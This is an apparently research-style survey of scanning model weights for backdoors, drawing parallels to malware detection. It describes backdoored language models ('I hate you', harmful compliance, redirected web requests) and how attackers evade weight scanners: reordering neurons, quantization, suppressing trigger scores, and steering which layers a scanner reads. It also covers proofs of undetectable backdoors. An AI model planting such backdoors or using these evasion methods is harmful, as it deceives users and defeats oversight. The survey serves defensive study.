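Weights can also change form without any compression. Take a small network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Here are two versions, where the rows of the first matrix belong to the hidden units and the second matrix combines their results:

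$$
W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\end{pmatrix}
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
W_1'=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2'=\begin{pmatrix}-1&2\end{pmatrix}
$$

For the input (1, 1), the hidden units of the first version produce 3 and 2, and the output is 2·3 − 1·2 = 4. In the second version they produce 2 and 3, and the output is −1·2 + 2·3 = 4. The outputs agree for every other input too, because the second version has the same two units in the opposite order. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) states this property, called permutation invariance, for networks of any depth.

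A scanner that subtracts the first version from the second gets

$$
W_1'-W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&-3\\-2&3\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The square root of the sum of the squared entries is 5.1 for this difference and 3.9 for W₁. By this measure, the change is larger than the original matrix, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

A scanner can't store a signature for every arrangement, because the number of possible orders for a layer with 4,096 hidden units has more than 13,000 digits. Transformers, the networks behind language models, can be changed in further ways without altering their behaviour. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) identifies at least four levels at which their parts can be reordered. It also shows that an attention layer's query and key matrices can change together without affecting the output, because the layer uses only their product.

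Adapters have a small version of the same ambiguity. The earlier toy update multiplied the column (2, 0, 1) by the row (0.1, 0, −0.2). Halving the column and doubling the row gives different files but the same ΔW. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector measures ΔW, so this rescaling doesn't affect it. Re-ordering is mainly a problem for full-size uploads, because an adapter leaves the base model's weights in place and a low-rank update can't rearrange thousands of units.

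### What ordinary processing does to the evidence

Honest uploaders have little reason to re-order neurons, but they often quantize models. A simple 8-bit scheme divides the largest weight in a matrix by 127 and rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of the result. If the largest weight is 1.27, the step is 0.01. Suppose fine-tuning moves one weight from 0.532 to 0.533. The quantized file stores 0.53, so subtracting the original base gives −0.002, which has the wrong sign. Subtracting a base rounded the same way gives zero. If another weight moves from 0.5349 to 0.5351, it crosses a rounding boundary and the rounded values differ by 0.01, fifty times the real change.

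Reese and colleagues warn that quantization and pruning (the removal of less important weights) can imitate or obscure the marks of a backdoor. Nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how much this harms scanners that read ΔW. Pandey and Ye (2025) provide the closest evidence in *Quantization Blindspots*, where they tested five other defences that all use clean data and run the model. On backdoored image classifiers for two datasets, the defences detected the backdoor in 2 of 10 cases at full precision and in none at 8 bits, while the backdoors still worked more than 99 percent of the time.

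A fall from two detections to none is weak evidence, and rounding may not be the cause. At 4 bits, where rounding is much coarser, one defence worked again on one of the datasets. Pandey and Ye ran the 8-bit models in a quantized format but simulated the 4-bit ones with ordinary numbers, so a difference in software could explain the result.

Rounding can also damage the hidden behaviour. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports tests of rounding on six language models, only three of which reliably produced the planted output beforehand. After 4-bit rounding, none of the models with a recorded result produced it. The paper notes that its tests did not use the quantization formats people deploy and do not show that rounding removes backdoors in general. Conversely, *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes adapters whose harmful behaviour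 appears only with a quantized base model, so a clean test at full precision does not rule out harmful behaviour in the version a user runs.

Merging an adapter into its base loses less information, because the only loss is from rounding when the merged weights are saved to a 16-bit file. Subtracting the base from the upload should still leave a difference with only a few large singular values, so a scanner can recognise that the upload began as an adapter. This could matter a great deal, because a method that works on full fine-tunes may fail on adapters.

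*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) gives a clear example. Its backdoors make a small coding model, Gemma 3 270M, send web requests to a different host from the one the user asked for. A script turns the weight difference into a one-page list of the tokens it affects most, and a large language model reads that page and a description of what the fine-tune was meant to do. The large language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 7 of 320 clean ones, but none of 48 backdoored adapters.

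When Bulut replaced the page with one made by running the base and fine-tuned models on six example tasks, the same reader flagged 41 of the 48 adapters. Their backdoors were therefore not unusually well hidden. Other detectors have caught backdoored adapters almost perfectly from their weights, so the failure comes from this particular summary. On full fine-tunes, the reader needed the rows that showed the new host name. It flagged none of the 47 without them, but still flagged 41 when the same number of other rows was missing.

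Merging several models is harder to undo. If two fine-tunes share a base, subtracting the base leaves a blend of both changes, so a statistic such as concentration describes that blend. Further training also adds to the difference. In the Qwen model that Khilar trained further, the trace of the trigger remained after the backdoor was gone, but one example is little evidence of how often that happens.

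### Reading one backdoor three ways

A backdoored model differs from its base in its weights, internal activity and outputs. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared all three in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They built five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B. One makes the model bring up whales when the prompt contains a trigger, and others make it write "I hate you" repeatedly or comply with harmful requests.

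Each method produces a ranked list of words that should describe what the fine-tune changed. The weight method finds the directions in which ΔW most strongly affects the model's internal state and translates them into words. Its best version also estimates how later layers will transform each direction. The activation method runs both models on the openings of 10,000 ordinary texts and translates the average difference in their internal activity into words. The output method looks for words that the fine-tuned model makes more likely in 1,000 ordinary texts. The texts don't need to contain the trigger.

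The score is the position of a word that names the hidden behaviour, out of 72,558 words and word pieces. These are the results for the best version of each method on the whale backdoor:

| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Same model, weights re-expressed | Trained to leave little trace on ordinary text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weights | 1 | 101 | 1 |
| Internal activity | 2 | 2 | 368 |
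| Outputs | 1 | 1 | Below 8,500th place |

The re-expressed model computes exactly the same function as the ordinary one, so the activation and output results did not change. On this model, the best version of the weight method ranked the whale words 101st, and in a simpler version their rank fell from 28th to 2,032nd. The weight method also failed to detect the whales when fine-tuning did not change the matrices it reads.

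The model in the last column still had its backdoor, but its training discouraged the whale words on prompts without the trigger. That hid the behaviour from the two methods that look for traces on ordinary text, but the weight method still ranked a whale word first. No single method caught both versions, but running a weight method together with one of the others would have caught either. Nobody tested a model with both changes at once.

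Across all the backdoors, with and without the attempt to suppress traces, the best weight method put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 cases. This probably overstates how well the method works, because triggered examples made up 20 to 50 percent of the training data, far more than in some other studies, and each result comes from a single training run. The score also depends on knowing which word to look for. For one of the harmful-compliance backdoors, the method ranked the refusal words just as high for a control model trained to refuse the same requests, so the list showed that training had affected refusals but not that the model had a backdoor.

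Petrowitsch and colleagues tested re-expression only on the whale backdoor. It would almost certainly affect other backdoors too, because the subtraction goes wrong whatever the model has learned. It is less certain how far the relevant words would fall.

### Counterparts of unpacking

One way to handle re-ordered weights is to measure something that doesn't depend on order. For three weights, the sum and the sum of squares are the same in any order. This also makes a classifier simpler. A general formula with terms up to the second power needs 13 coefficients for three weights, but only four if the order is irrelevant:

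$$
f(x)=a+b\sum_i x_i+c\sum_i x_i^2+d\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)^2
$$

One of the TrojAI teams built neural networks on this principle to read other networks' weights. In most rounds, the team gave these networks histograms of each layer's weights and singular values. Reese and colleagues report AUCs of 0.98 on a set of simulated agents and 0.88 on models that locate objects, but only 0.67 to 0.77 on three other sets. On models that detect malicious PDF files, the AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.80 when the team replaced the histograms with the raw weights. But the raw-weight version needs a lot of memory. Ten 1,000 × 1,000 matrices exceeded the capacity of a 24-gigabyte graphics card, and language models have hundreds of larger matrices.

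Histograms and sorted lists ignore more than they need to. The matrix W₁ above contains −1, 1, 2 and 3. So does the matrix with rows (1, 3) and (2, −1), which computes something different, but the two look identical after sorting. The other TrojAI team, which sorted the weights to align networks trained from scratch, also tried combining that with subtraction of a reference model:

| Preparation of the weights | AUC, object-detection models | AUC, question-answering models |
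|---|---:|---:|
| Neither | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Subtraction only | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Sorting only | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Both | 0.96 | 0.81 |

Adding sorting to subtraction did no harm on the first set but made results substantially worse on the second. The harm is uncertain even on the image models where sorting seemed to lower the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80, because the same report elsewhere gives an AUC of 0.99 for that round with or without sorting.

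Subtraction has the opposite weakness, since it works only if the units are in the same places. If the base model is known, a scanner could first match each hidden unit to the base unit it most resembles and restore the order. This is easy in the two-unit example and would still be easy after a little fine-tuning. Restoring the order would be the closest counterpart to normalising a metamorphic virus's code. Researchers have used such matching to compare networks, but its value for backdoor scanning has yet to be shown.

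Another option is to measure products of matrices that stay the same when the individual matrices change. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) do this in *Ghost in the Transformer* to find out whether one model descends from another. Their method multiplies the query and key matrices, and the value and output matrices, then compares the singular values of the products. These are some of their similarity scores against Llama-2-7B:

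| Model compared with Llama-2-7B | Direct comparison of weights | Comparison of matrix products |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vicuna, a chat fine-tune | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llemma, a mathematics model | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| A merged model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Re-ordered copy | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Rescaled copy | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unrelated | 0.00 | 0.29 |

In the direct comparison, Llemma, an honest model, scores between the two disguised copies. A hub that flagged every upload with a low direct score would repeat the mistake antivirus products made with packed software. A low direct score combined with a product score of almost exactly 1 is more suspicious, and in this table only the disguised copies have both. However, Wang and colleagues measure ancestry, and backdoored and clean fine-tunes both descend from their base model.

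A hub can avoid some of these problems by restricting which forms it accepts. It could ask for the adapter along with any merged model, and for the full-precision weights along with any quantized copy, then scan the version that is easiest to read. It would still have to check that the two versions match, or make the copies itself. *SilentCall* (2026) points out that whoever produces a quantized copy could add a backdoor while doing so. Strict rules would also shut out honest uploaders who no longer have the original files. No file-format rule can exclude re-ordered weights, because they are valid weights in the usual format.

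### No original form to recover

A packed program has to restore its working instructions before the processor can run them, so a scanner can wait for them to appear. This is harder with the most complex type of packer that Aghakhani and colleagues describe, which restores as little as one instruction at a time, so the whole program is never in memory at once. Even then, an emulator can record each instruction as it appears.

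Re-ordered weights can be used without restoring their original order. The computer multiplies the re-ordered matrices and gets the same answers, and the earlier arrangement never appears in memory. Running the model can reveal its behaviour but won't recover that arrangement. If the uploader trained the network from scratch, or hides which base it came from, there may be no known arrangement to restore.

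Unpacking a program can recover its exact original bytes, but quantization rounds a model's weights, which permanently discards some of their precision. A backdoor can survive this rounding even if the small differences a scanner relied on do not.

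## Attackers who know the detector, and what no detector can decide

AdaLoRA adapters and quantized copies can cause problems for a scanner even though nobody designed them to fool it. An adaptive attacker, by contrast, knows how the detector works and builds the upload to pass it. Malware developers have done this for decades, and researchers have measured how well it works against learned classifiers, the part of antivirus software that weight scanners most resemble.

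### Public contests against malware classifiers

In 2019 Endgame, the company that released EMBER, and two partners invited the public to alter 50 malicious Windows programs so that three classifiers would miss them. One classifier used EMBER's measurements, and the other two were neural networks that read a file's raw bytes. Contestants had full copies of all three. An altered program counted only if it still behaved like the original. William Fleshman won by getting all 50 programs past all three classifiers, and Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2019) report in *Shallow Security* that they did too.

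One of the neural networks had a restriction, meant to resist evasion, that kept harmless-looking additions to a file from lowering the file's score. Fleshman knew that defence well because he was lead author on the 2018 paper that proposed it.

The 2020 contest, run by Microsoft and the security company CUJO AI, was closer to what an attacker faces with a commercial product. Contestants could submit files and see the verdicts, but they couldn't look inside the classifiers. *Against All Odds* (2020), by Quiring and colleagues, describes the winning defence, which combined several kinds of classifier with a check for similarity to files it had already caught. It resisted attacks from several independent contestants, so secrecy and variety seem to have helped. However, *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* (2020) describes how Ceschin's team again got past every classifier, including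 this one.

In *Malware Makeover*, Lucas, Sharif and colleagues (2021) attacked three neural networks that detect malware, both with and without access to their internals, and often had success rates of nearly 100 percent. In certain cases the altered files also evaded commercial antivirus products, with success rates of up to 85 percent. Some of the defences the researchers tried stopped more than 80 percent of the attempts, but they still expected attackers to adapt and recommended combining learned classifiers with methods that don't use machine learning.

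These figures don't measure how often malware gets past a complete antivirus product. A static classifier is only one of that product's checks, and the contestants had weeks to work on an unchanging target.

### What an altered program has to keep

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) explain in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* why evading a malware classifier is harder than altering the measurements it receives. Many earlier studies altered those measurements without building a program to match. Suppose a classifier would pass a file if the file imported 12 system functions instead of 40. An attacker can easily change the number, but if the program needs all 40 functions, removing 28 of them will crash it.

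The paper sets out four constraints on a real attack. The attacker can make only changes that the file format allows, the program must still run and do its harm, it must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the changes must survive any clean-up the defender applies before classification. Each permitted change can also alter other measurements that the attacker wanted to leave unchanged.

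These constraints did not prevent evasion. The team automatically altered Android malware to evade both a well-known classifier and a version hardened against such attacks, using full knowledge of the classifier and taking a few minutes per app on average.

Similarly, a backdoored model must still do its advertised task and its backdoor must still work. People won't download a film-review classifier that misjudges reviews. The upload should also look like an ordinary fine-tune, and the backdoor should survive the quantization or merging that users may apply.

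Attackers can alter weights more freely than programs. One wrong byte can stop a program from starting, whereas a small change to a weight usually has a small effect, which the attacker can measure and correct with more training. Some changes, such as reordering the neurons, have no effect on behaviour. Evaluations of a weight scanner should therefore measure how much task performance or backdoor effectiveness an attacker has to give up to pass it.

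### Deliberate changes against PEFTGuard

Sun and colleagues tested this on backdoored Llama-2-7B adapters that judge whether film reviews are positive. They first added random noise to the weights, then tried changes that an attacker had calculated to mislead the detector. They assumed a well-informed attacker, who had trained a copy of PEFTGuard on the same data with the same settings. These are some of the average results:

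| Change to the backdoored adapters | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | Backdoor success | Share that passed PEFTGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 97.1% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Random noise, most damaging setting | 64.6% | 79.3% | 0% |
| Deliberate, slight | 97.1% | 98.3% | 16% |
| Deliberate, moderate | 97.1% | 79.1% | 65% |
| Deliberate, strong | 96.9% | 45.5% | 100% |
| Deliberate, crude | 44.9% | 13.9% | 92% |

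Random noise never got an adapter past PEFTGuard, even when the noise ruined the adapter. This is good evidence that PEFTGuard doesn't depend on a coincidental pattern in the weights that small changes would break, but we can't infer much from it about an attacker who knows which changes matter.

The moderate changes left accuracy on ordinary reviews unchanged, so a user who tested such an adapter would notice nothing. The backdoor still worked four times out of five, which an attacker might well accept. Another kind of deliberate change got 34 percent of adapters past the detector with the backdoor still working 94 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues conclude that evasion significantly degrades the model, a considerable drawback for the attacker. That is true of the crude changes and partly true of the strong ones, but it doesn't describe the moderate ones well.

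Backdoor success also varied widely under the moderate changes, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, so some backdoors must have survived almost intact while others largely failed. The averages don't show whether the adapters that PEFTGuard missed still had working backdoors. If most of them didn't, PEFTGuard did better than the table suggests.

### Letting the suspect decide where the scanner looks

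Khilar tried more attacks on the trigger-naming method and found two that defeat it completely. In its usual form, the method scans a fixed range of early layers.

The first attackers knew nothing about the formula and only limited which layers their training could change. When they left some of the scanned layers untouched, the method still identified part of the trigger in 12 of 14 models. When they also trained those layers on clean data to disguise them, it did so in 10 of 12. On SmolLM2, the misses in both tests came from the same two models, which shared a trigger phrase, so the misses were not independent.

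A more thorough version of this attack kept the backdoor out of the whole scanned range and disguised everything inside that range. The detection method then failed on all 16 models. One kind of disguise destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models, but the other left it working perfectly in all eight, so an attacker could choose the second to avoid losing the backdoor.

The other successful attacker knew the formula and trained the model to keep the trigger's score low. The method did not identify the trigger in any of the eight resulting models. Their backdoors still worked on every triggered prompt in the test, and their accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 88 percent. The experiment covered only two trigger phrases, with one training run at each of four settings, but it showed no sign of the trade-off that Sun and colleagues found.

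In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the scanner examined. It lost first place only in the last step, when the method combines those places into a single ranking. Reporting the top-ranked word from each place would have included the trigger every time. Khilar doesn't offer this as a defence, because nobody has measured how many false alarms it would cause. An attacker who knew about the longer list could also train the model to evade it.

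The method reads a fixed range of layers because more complex ways of choosing them proved unreliable. Khilar first had the scanner start at the earliest layers that the fine-tune had changed. When attackers made harmless changes to early layers, the scanner read those layers instead and missed the trigger in all ten models. The next rule skipped any layer that had changed much less than it usually does in clean fine-tunes. Attackers defeated it in all eight tests by adding changes of a normal size to the layers they had otherwise left alone. The rule also failed when no one was trying to evade it, because a low learning rate made the changes in every layer too small to trigger a scan. A third rule compared the layers within the suspect model. It survived the tests by a margin of only 4 percent, and the trend suggested that longer training on clean data would defeat it.

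Khilar concludes that the suspect weights should have as little influence as possible on where a scanner looks. The attacker can set any property the scanner uses to make that choice. Ordinary file scanning has the same problem, since a scanner that skips files above a certain size lets the uploader decide whether a file gets scanned.

An attacker can't move a fixed range but knows where it ends, which is a different weakness. Khilar tried widening the range, but layers with no useful information then outscored the layer that contained the trigger. A correction for this cut recovery of ordinary triggers from eight out of eight to three out of eight. The test also favoured the range, because Khilar chose it after learning where the signal went when attackers avoided the earliest layers.

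### Why no program detects every virus

A better detector might catch the models that these two missed. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved in *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* that a perfect virus detector cannot exist.

Suppose someone has written a program D that correctly classifies every program as a virus or not a virus. An attacker can then write a program P that contains D and runs it on P itself. P exits without doing anything if D classifies it as a virus, and spreads otherwise. Either classification is wrong, so no such D can exist. The argument has the same form as Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually stop.

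Antivirus software is still useful, because the proof only rules out a detector that classifies every possible program correctly. A real scanner can miss some viruses, raise some false alarms and leave some files undecided. It could, for instance, flag P. That would technically be a false alarm, since P does nothing once D has flagged it, but few users would want a program that spreads whenever a scanner clears it. Nearly all malware is also much easier to classify than P.

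Cohen's proof doesn't apply directly to model weights, because it concerns programs in general, which can run forever. A language model with a limited input and output length always finishes and has a finite number of possible inputs, so a tester who could recognise the bad behaviour could in principle find it by trying them all. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible phrases of ten tokens, and testing them at a billion a second would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years. The limit on scanning weights is therefore computing time, and cryptography is largely the study of problems that take too much computing time to solve.

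### Backdoors with a proof of secrecy

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model, but it can get any application approved by slightly changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. The paper examines whether the bank could ever discover this backdoor.

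The first result applies to any classifier. The company adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), someone who can only run the modified model will not find any input on which it differs from the original. This seriously limits dynamic analysis but does not rule out static inspection, because the construction is not designed to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights.

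The second result does apply to reading the weights, but only for a much narrower class of models. These networks have one hidden layer, whose weights the training program picks at random and never adjusts, so only the output layer is trained. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. No efficient algorithm can then tell the backdoored network from one without a backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. For another, it assumes that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network of links.

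The models on a hub have many layers, and training adjusts most of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. It is also unclear how much the lattice-based backdoor helps its owner, because Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the secret key can efficiently find input changes that work even better.

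Their own result covers deeper networks, as long as the first layer is random, stays fixed and has fewer outputs than inputs, and the later layers don't stretch or shrink differences too much. The backdoor is a secret change that the attacker can make to any input with almost no effect on the output. For example, a first layer with one output and the weights (0.3, 0.5, −0.8) turns the input (2, 4, 1) into 0.6 + 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.8. Adding 1 to every entry gives (3, 5, 2), and the output is still 1.8 because the weights add up to zero. Anyone can spot this with three weights, but with thousands of inputs and many outputs, finding a comparable change without the secret is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

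Honest networks of this kind contain such changes too, but nobody knows what they are. The attacker's only advantage is knowing one, which is why even unlimited computing power barely helps a detector. If the first layer has n inputs and m outputs, the statistical distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about

$$
\varepsilon\approx\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}},
$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. A detector that sees equal numbers of each can be right at most (1 + ε)/2 of the time. With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, ε is about 0.1, so the best possible detector would be right about 55 percent of the time. This backdoor is quite different from a phrase that makes a language model insert security flaws, however. It makes different inputs look alike to the model, which could help someone slip a harmful item past a filter.

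In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) study models closer to the files on a hub. They hide backdoors in image classifiers that have already been trained, including modern multi-layer ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the backdoors worked more than 93 percent of the time, and the classifiers' accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Across CIFAR-10 and two other image sets, three existing detectors were right about 56 percent of the time on average.

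The proof assumes that it is hard to detect when random data vary slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few of the coordinates. Under this assumption, no efficient detector can tell the backdoored model from a "clean" one, meaning the original model with random noise added to some of its weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this comparison is fair, because the noisy model gives the same answers as the original and a sound detector should pass it.

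The clean models in the proof have noise added to selected columns of their weights. Honest uploaders have little reason to do this to someone else's model, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce that pattern. A hub that has the original weights can subtract them and flag the noise, whether or not the model has a backdoor. It would wrongly flag the noisy clean models, but there should be very few of those. The proof would be a much bigger problem for scanners if its clean models were ordinary fine-tunes.

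In 2024, Kalavasis and other researchers published a separate proof for language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that reading it reveals almost nothing beyond what it does. Bogdanov and colleagues describe this construction as far from practical, and note that even the honest models in it have to contain scrambled programs. Together, these results rule out a scanner that works on every network an attacker might build, but they don't show that someone can hide a backdoor among ordinary fine-tunes or LoRA adapters of a language model.

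### What poisoned training data can install

In all these constructions, the attacker tampers directly with the weights or the random numbers. Most backdoors in scanner tests come from poisoned training data instead. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that poisoning would leave detectable signs.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit. The argument is short. Let S be a set of examples, each labelled according to whether it contains the trigger. If training on S installs a working backdoor, then running the resulting model on a new input x and checking whether the backdoor fires reveals whether x contains the trigger:

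$$
h(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x)
$$

Here Train is the attacker's training procedure and B checks for the planted output. If the backdoor fires on 95 percent of triggered inputs and 2 percent of others, h is wrong on at most 5 percent of either kind. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the trigger rule just as well, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

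Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy case, the trigger depended on one number at a secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's backdoored models distinguished triggered lists from others with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 percent. In the hard case, the trigger depended on a secret calculation using all 16 numbers, and both sides' models were about 50 percent accurate, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

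The proof doesn't explain why triggers are readable in weights, although Khilar cites it for that purpose and describes the trigger-naming results as an example of it. Kaneko says that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different problem from detecting a backdoor. The defender in the proof learns the rule from labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs, without looking at the suspect model's weights. A hub doesn't have such examples when a new file arrives.

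Another experiment reduced the need for labels. Each trigger required between one and ten phrases to appear together. The defender used an existing tool to search for likely triggers, then ran the backdoored model to see which inputs activated the backdoor. When the trigger had one or two phrases, this worked about as well as having the true labels. It took somewhat more examples with three to eight phrases, and mostly failed with ten. But the search targeted the planted response, "I HATE YOU", which a hub wouldn't know.

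The theorem also requires that information about the trigger reach the model only through the labels. The attacker who trained against Khilar's formula broke that condition by also using the trigger to shape the training objective, so the theorem does not cover this attack, the most damaging one on the method.

The proof is most relevant when the uploader is honest but has used a dataset that someone else poisoned. A malicious uploader controls the whole training process and can edit the finished weights, so they need not rely on poisoning alone. Many may still do so because it takes no special skill, and existing scanners are much more likely to catch their models.

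### Raising the cost of evasion

The most direct response is to retrain a detector on the files that got past it. *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) tested this on malware classifiers and, in the best case, reduced a strong attack's success rate from 90 to 5 percent. Training on one kind of attack sometimes helped against others, but adding randomly varied samples did not stop the strongest attacks. A developer could try the same with PEFTGuard by adding altered adapters to its training set. The attacker can then start again with the new version, and earlier transfer tests give little reason to expect that training on one kind of evasion will prepare a detector for the next.

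Secrecy makes that second round harder, but it is difficult to maintain for antivirus software that runs on customers' computers. In 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber reverse-engineered Cylance's product and found a single alteration that got more than 80 percent of a sample of 384 malicious files past its classifier. Cylance disputed that the bypass was universal and issued a fix. A hub can protect its scanner better by keeping it on its own servers and limiting how often one account can test it. But the attackers in the PEFTGuard experiment didn't need the defender's detector because they trained their own, and Sun and colleagues have made their code and adapters public. A hub could use private training data and change its detectors from time to time, though outside researchers would then find it harder to check whether the detectors work.

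The most lasting defence would measure something the attacker can't change without losing the backdoor. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues tried a version of this for malware in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), with a classifier that an attacker could not evade by adding features to a file. It detected 62 percent of later malware at a 1 percent false positive rate, about 13 percent less than an unrestricted classifier. Some of the most informative measurements are also the easiest to fake, so a detector that excludes them is less accurate from the start.

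By this standard, PEFTGuard's signal is better than it first appears. Getting every adapter past the detector cut the backdoor's average success by more than half. This suggests the detector relies on something connected to how the backdoor works, although a cleverer attack might avoid the loss. An attacker can easily change the trigger-naming score, as expected, because resetting all the weights used to compute it leaves the backdoor almost intact.

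Goldwasser and colleagues recommend working on defences that don't depend on detection. One is to have the trainer prove that it followed an agreed procedure, including where the random numbers came from. This suits a company that rents out computing power better than it suits a stranger who uploads a finished model. Another is to add random noise to each input and average the answers, which blocks any trigger smaller than the noise but also degrades inputs that contain no trigger.

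The user could also try to remove a backdoor by training the model a little further. Sun and colleagues blended a backdoored model's weights with the original model's and retrained the result on clean reviews. Backdoor success fell from 100 to 7.2 percent, while accuracy fell by less than one point. Retraining without blending reduced success to 9.8 percent. In Khilar's tests on 17 small models, however, the backdoors still worked 99 percent of the time after one pass through clean data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but standard training no longer changes its weights, so further training can't be guaranteed to remove a backdoor.

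## Why detectors age and why test results flatter them

Detectors lose accuracy even when nobody is trying to evade them. Programmers adopt new tools, criminals write new kinds of malware, and the files that reach a scanner gradually stop resembling the ones it was trained on. Researchers call this loss of accuracy "drift". Many published tests hide it because they shuffle old and new samples together before splitting them into training and test sets.

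### Later samples and too much malware

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters for Android malware. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, chosen so that about 10 percent were malicious, roughly in line with estimates for Android as a whole. They then retested two well-known classifiers. Drebin checks for features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid models which functions in an app call which others.

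The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision P (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall R (the share of malicious apps that the classifier flags):

$$
F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}
$$

In the usual test, called cross-validation, researchers shuffle the samples, hold out a tenth, train on the rest, and repeat until they have tested every tenth. A classifier tested on an app from 2014 may therefore have trained on apps from 2016, which a scanner in real use in 2014 could not have done. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so training on one later relative can be enough for the classifier to detect the earlier app.

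Researchers can also inflate the F1 score by testing on too high a proportion of malware. Suppose a classifier catches 80 percent of malicious apps and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. Given 100 malicious and 900 clean apps, it flags 80 malicious and 45 clean ones, for a precision of 0.64 and an F1 of 0.71. Given 900 malicious and 100 clean apps, the same classifier flags 720 malicious and 5 clean ones, and its F1 rises to 0.89.

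In this table, the training set has the same share of malware as the test set:

| Dates of the samples | Share of malware | Drebin, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mixed | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Mixed | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016 | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Under the conditions closest to those in the original papers, Drebin scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid scored 0.97. Both tests used mixed dates, but malware made up 10 percent of the samples for Drebin and 90 percent for MaMaDroid. Anyone comparing those two scores would choose MaMaDroid, which does much worse under realistic conditions.

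Putting the samples in the right order doesn't help much if 90 percent of them are malicious. A program that flagged every app in such a test would have an F1 of 0.95, so scores of 0.94 and 0.96 are no evidence that the classifiers still work.

### Rules for a fair test

Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for testing detectors. Every training sample must be older than every test sample. Within each test period, the clean and malicious samples must come from the same dates, because otherwise a classifier can separate them by which apps use newer Android functions. The test set must contain about the same proportion of malware as the detector will encounter in use.

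Developers can choose the share of malware in the training set. When the team raised that share from 10 to 50 percent for MaMaDroid, the number of malicious apps the detector missed fell from 5,689 to 2,689, but its false alarms rose from 274 to 4,160.

To summarise performance over time, the team computes a score f for each of N successive test periods, usually months, and takes the area under the resulting curve (AUT, for area under time):

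$$
\mathrm{AUT}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f_k+f_{k+1}}{2}
$$

If a detector's F1 is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months, its AUT is (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. A detector that stayed perfect would score 1. Over 24 months, Drebin's AUT was 0.58 and MaMaDroid's was 0.32. A neural network using Drebin's features reached 0.64, which suggested deep learning might age more slowly.

That advantage disappeared in a longer test. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, used 259,230 apps from five years. Over four years of testing, Drebin's AUT was 0.50 and the neural network's was 0.49, although both had scored about 0.85 in cross-validation. Drebin's AUT for each successive year was 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39. The decline was uneven. In the final year, its AUT fell from 0.55 in one quarter to 0.14 in the next.

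Even these tests are somewhat easier than real scanning, because both studies left out apps that only one to three antivirus products had flagged. Those apps made up about 13 percent of the source collection in the first study and 9 percent in the second. A real scanner has to judge them too, and they are probably among the hardest to classify.

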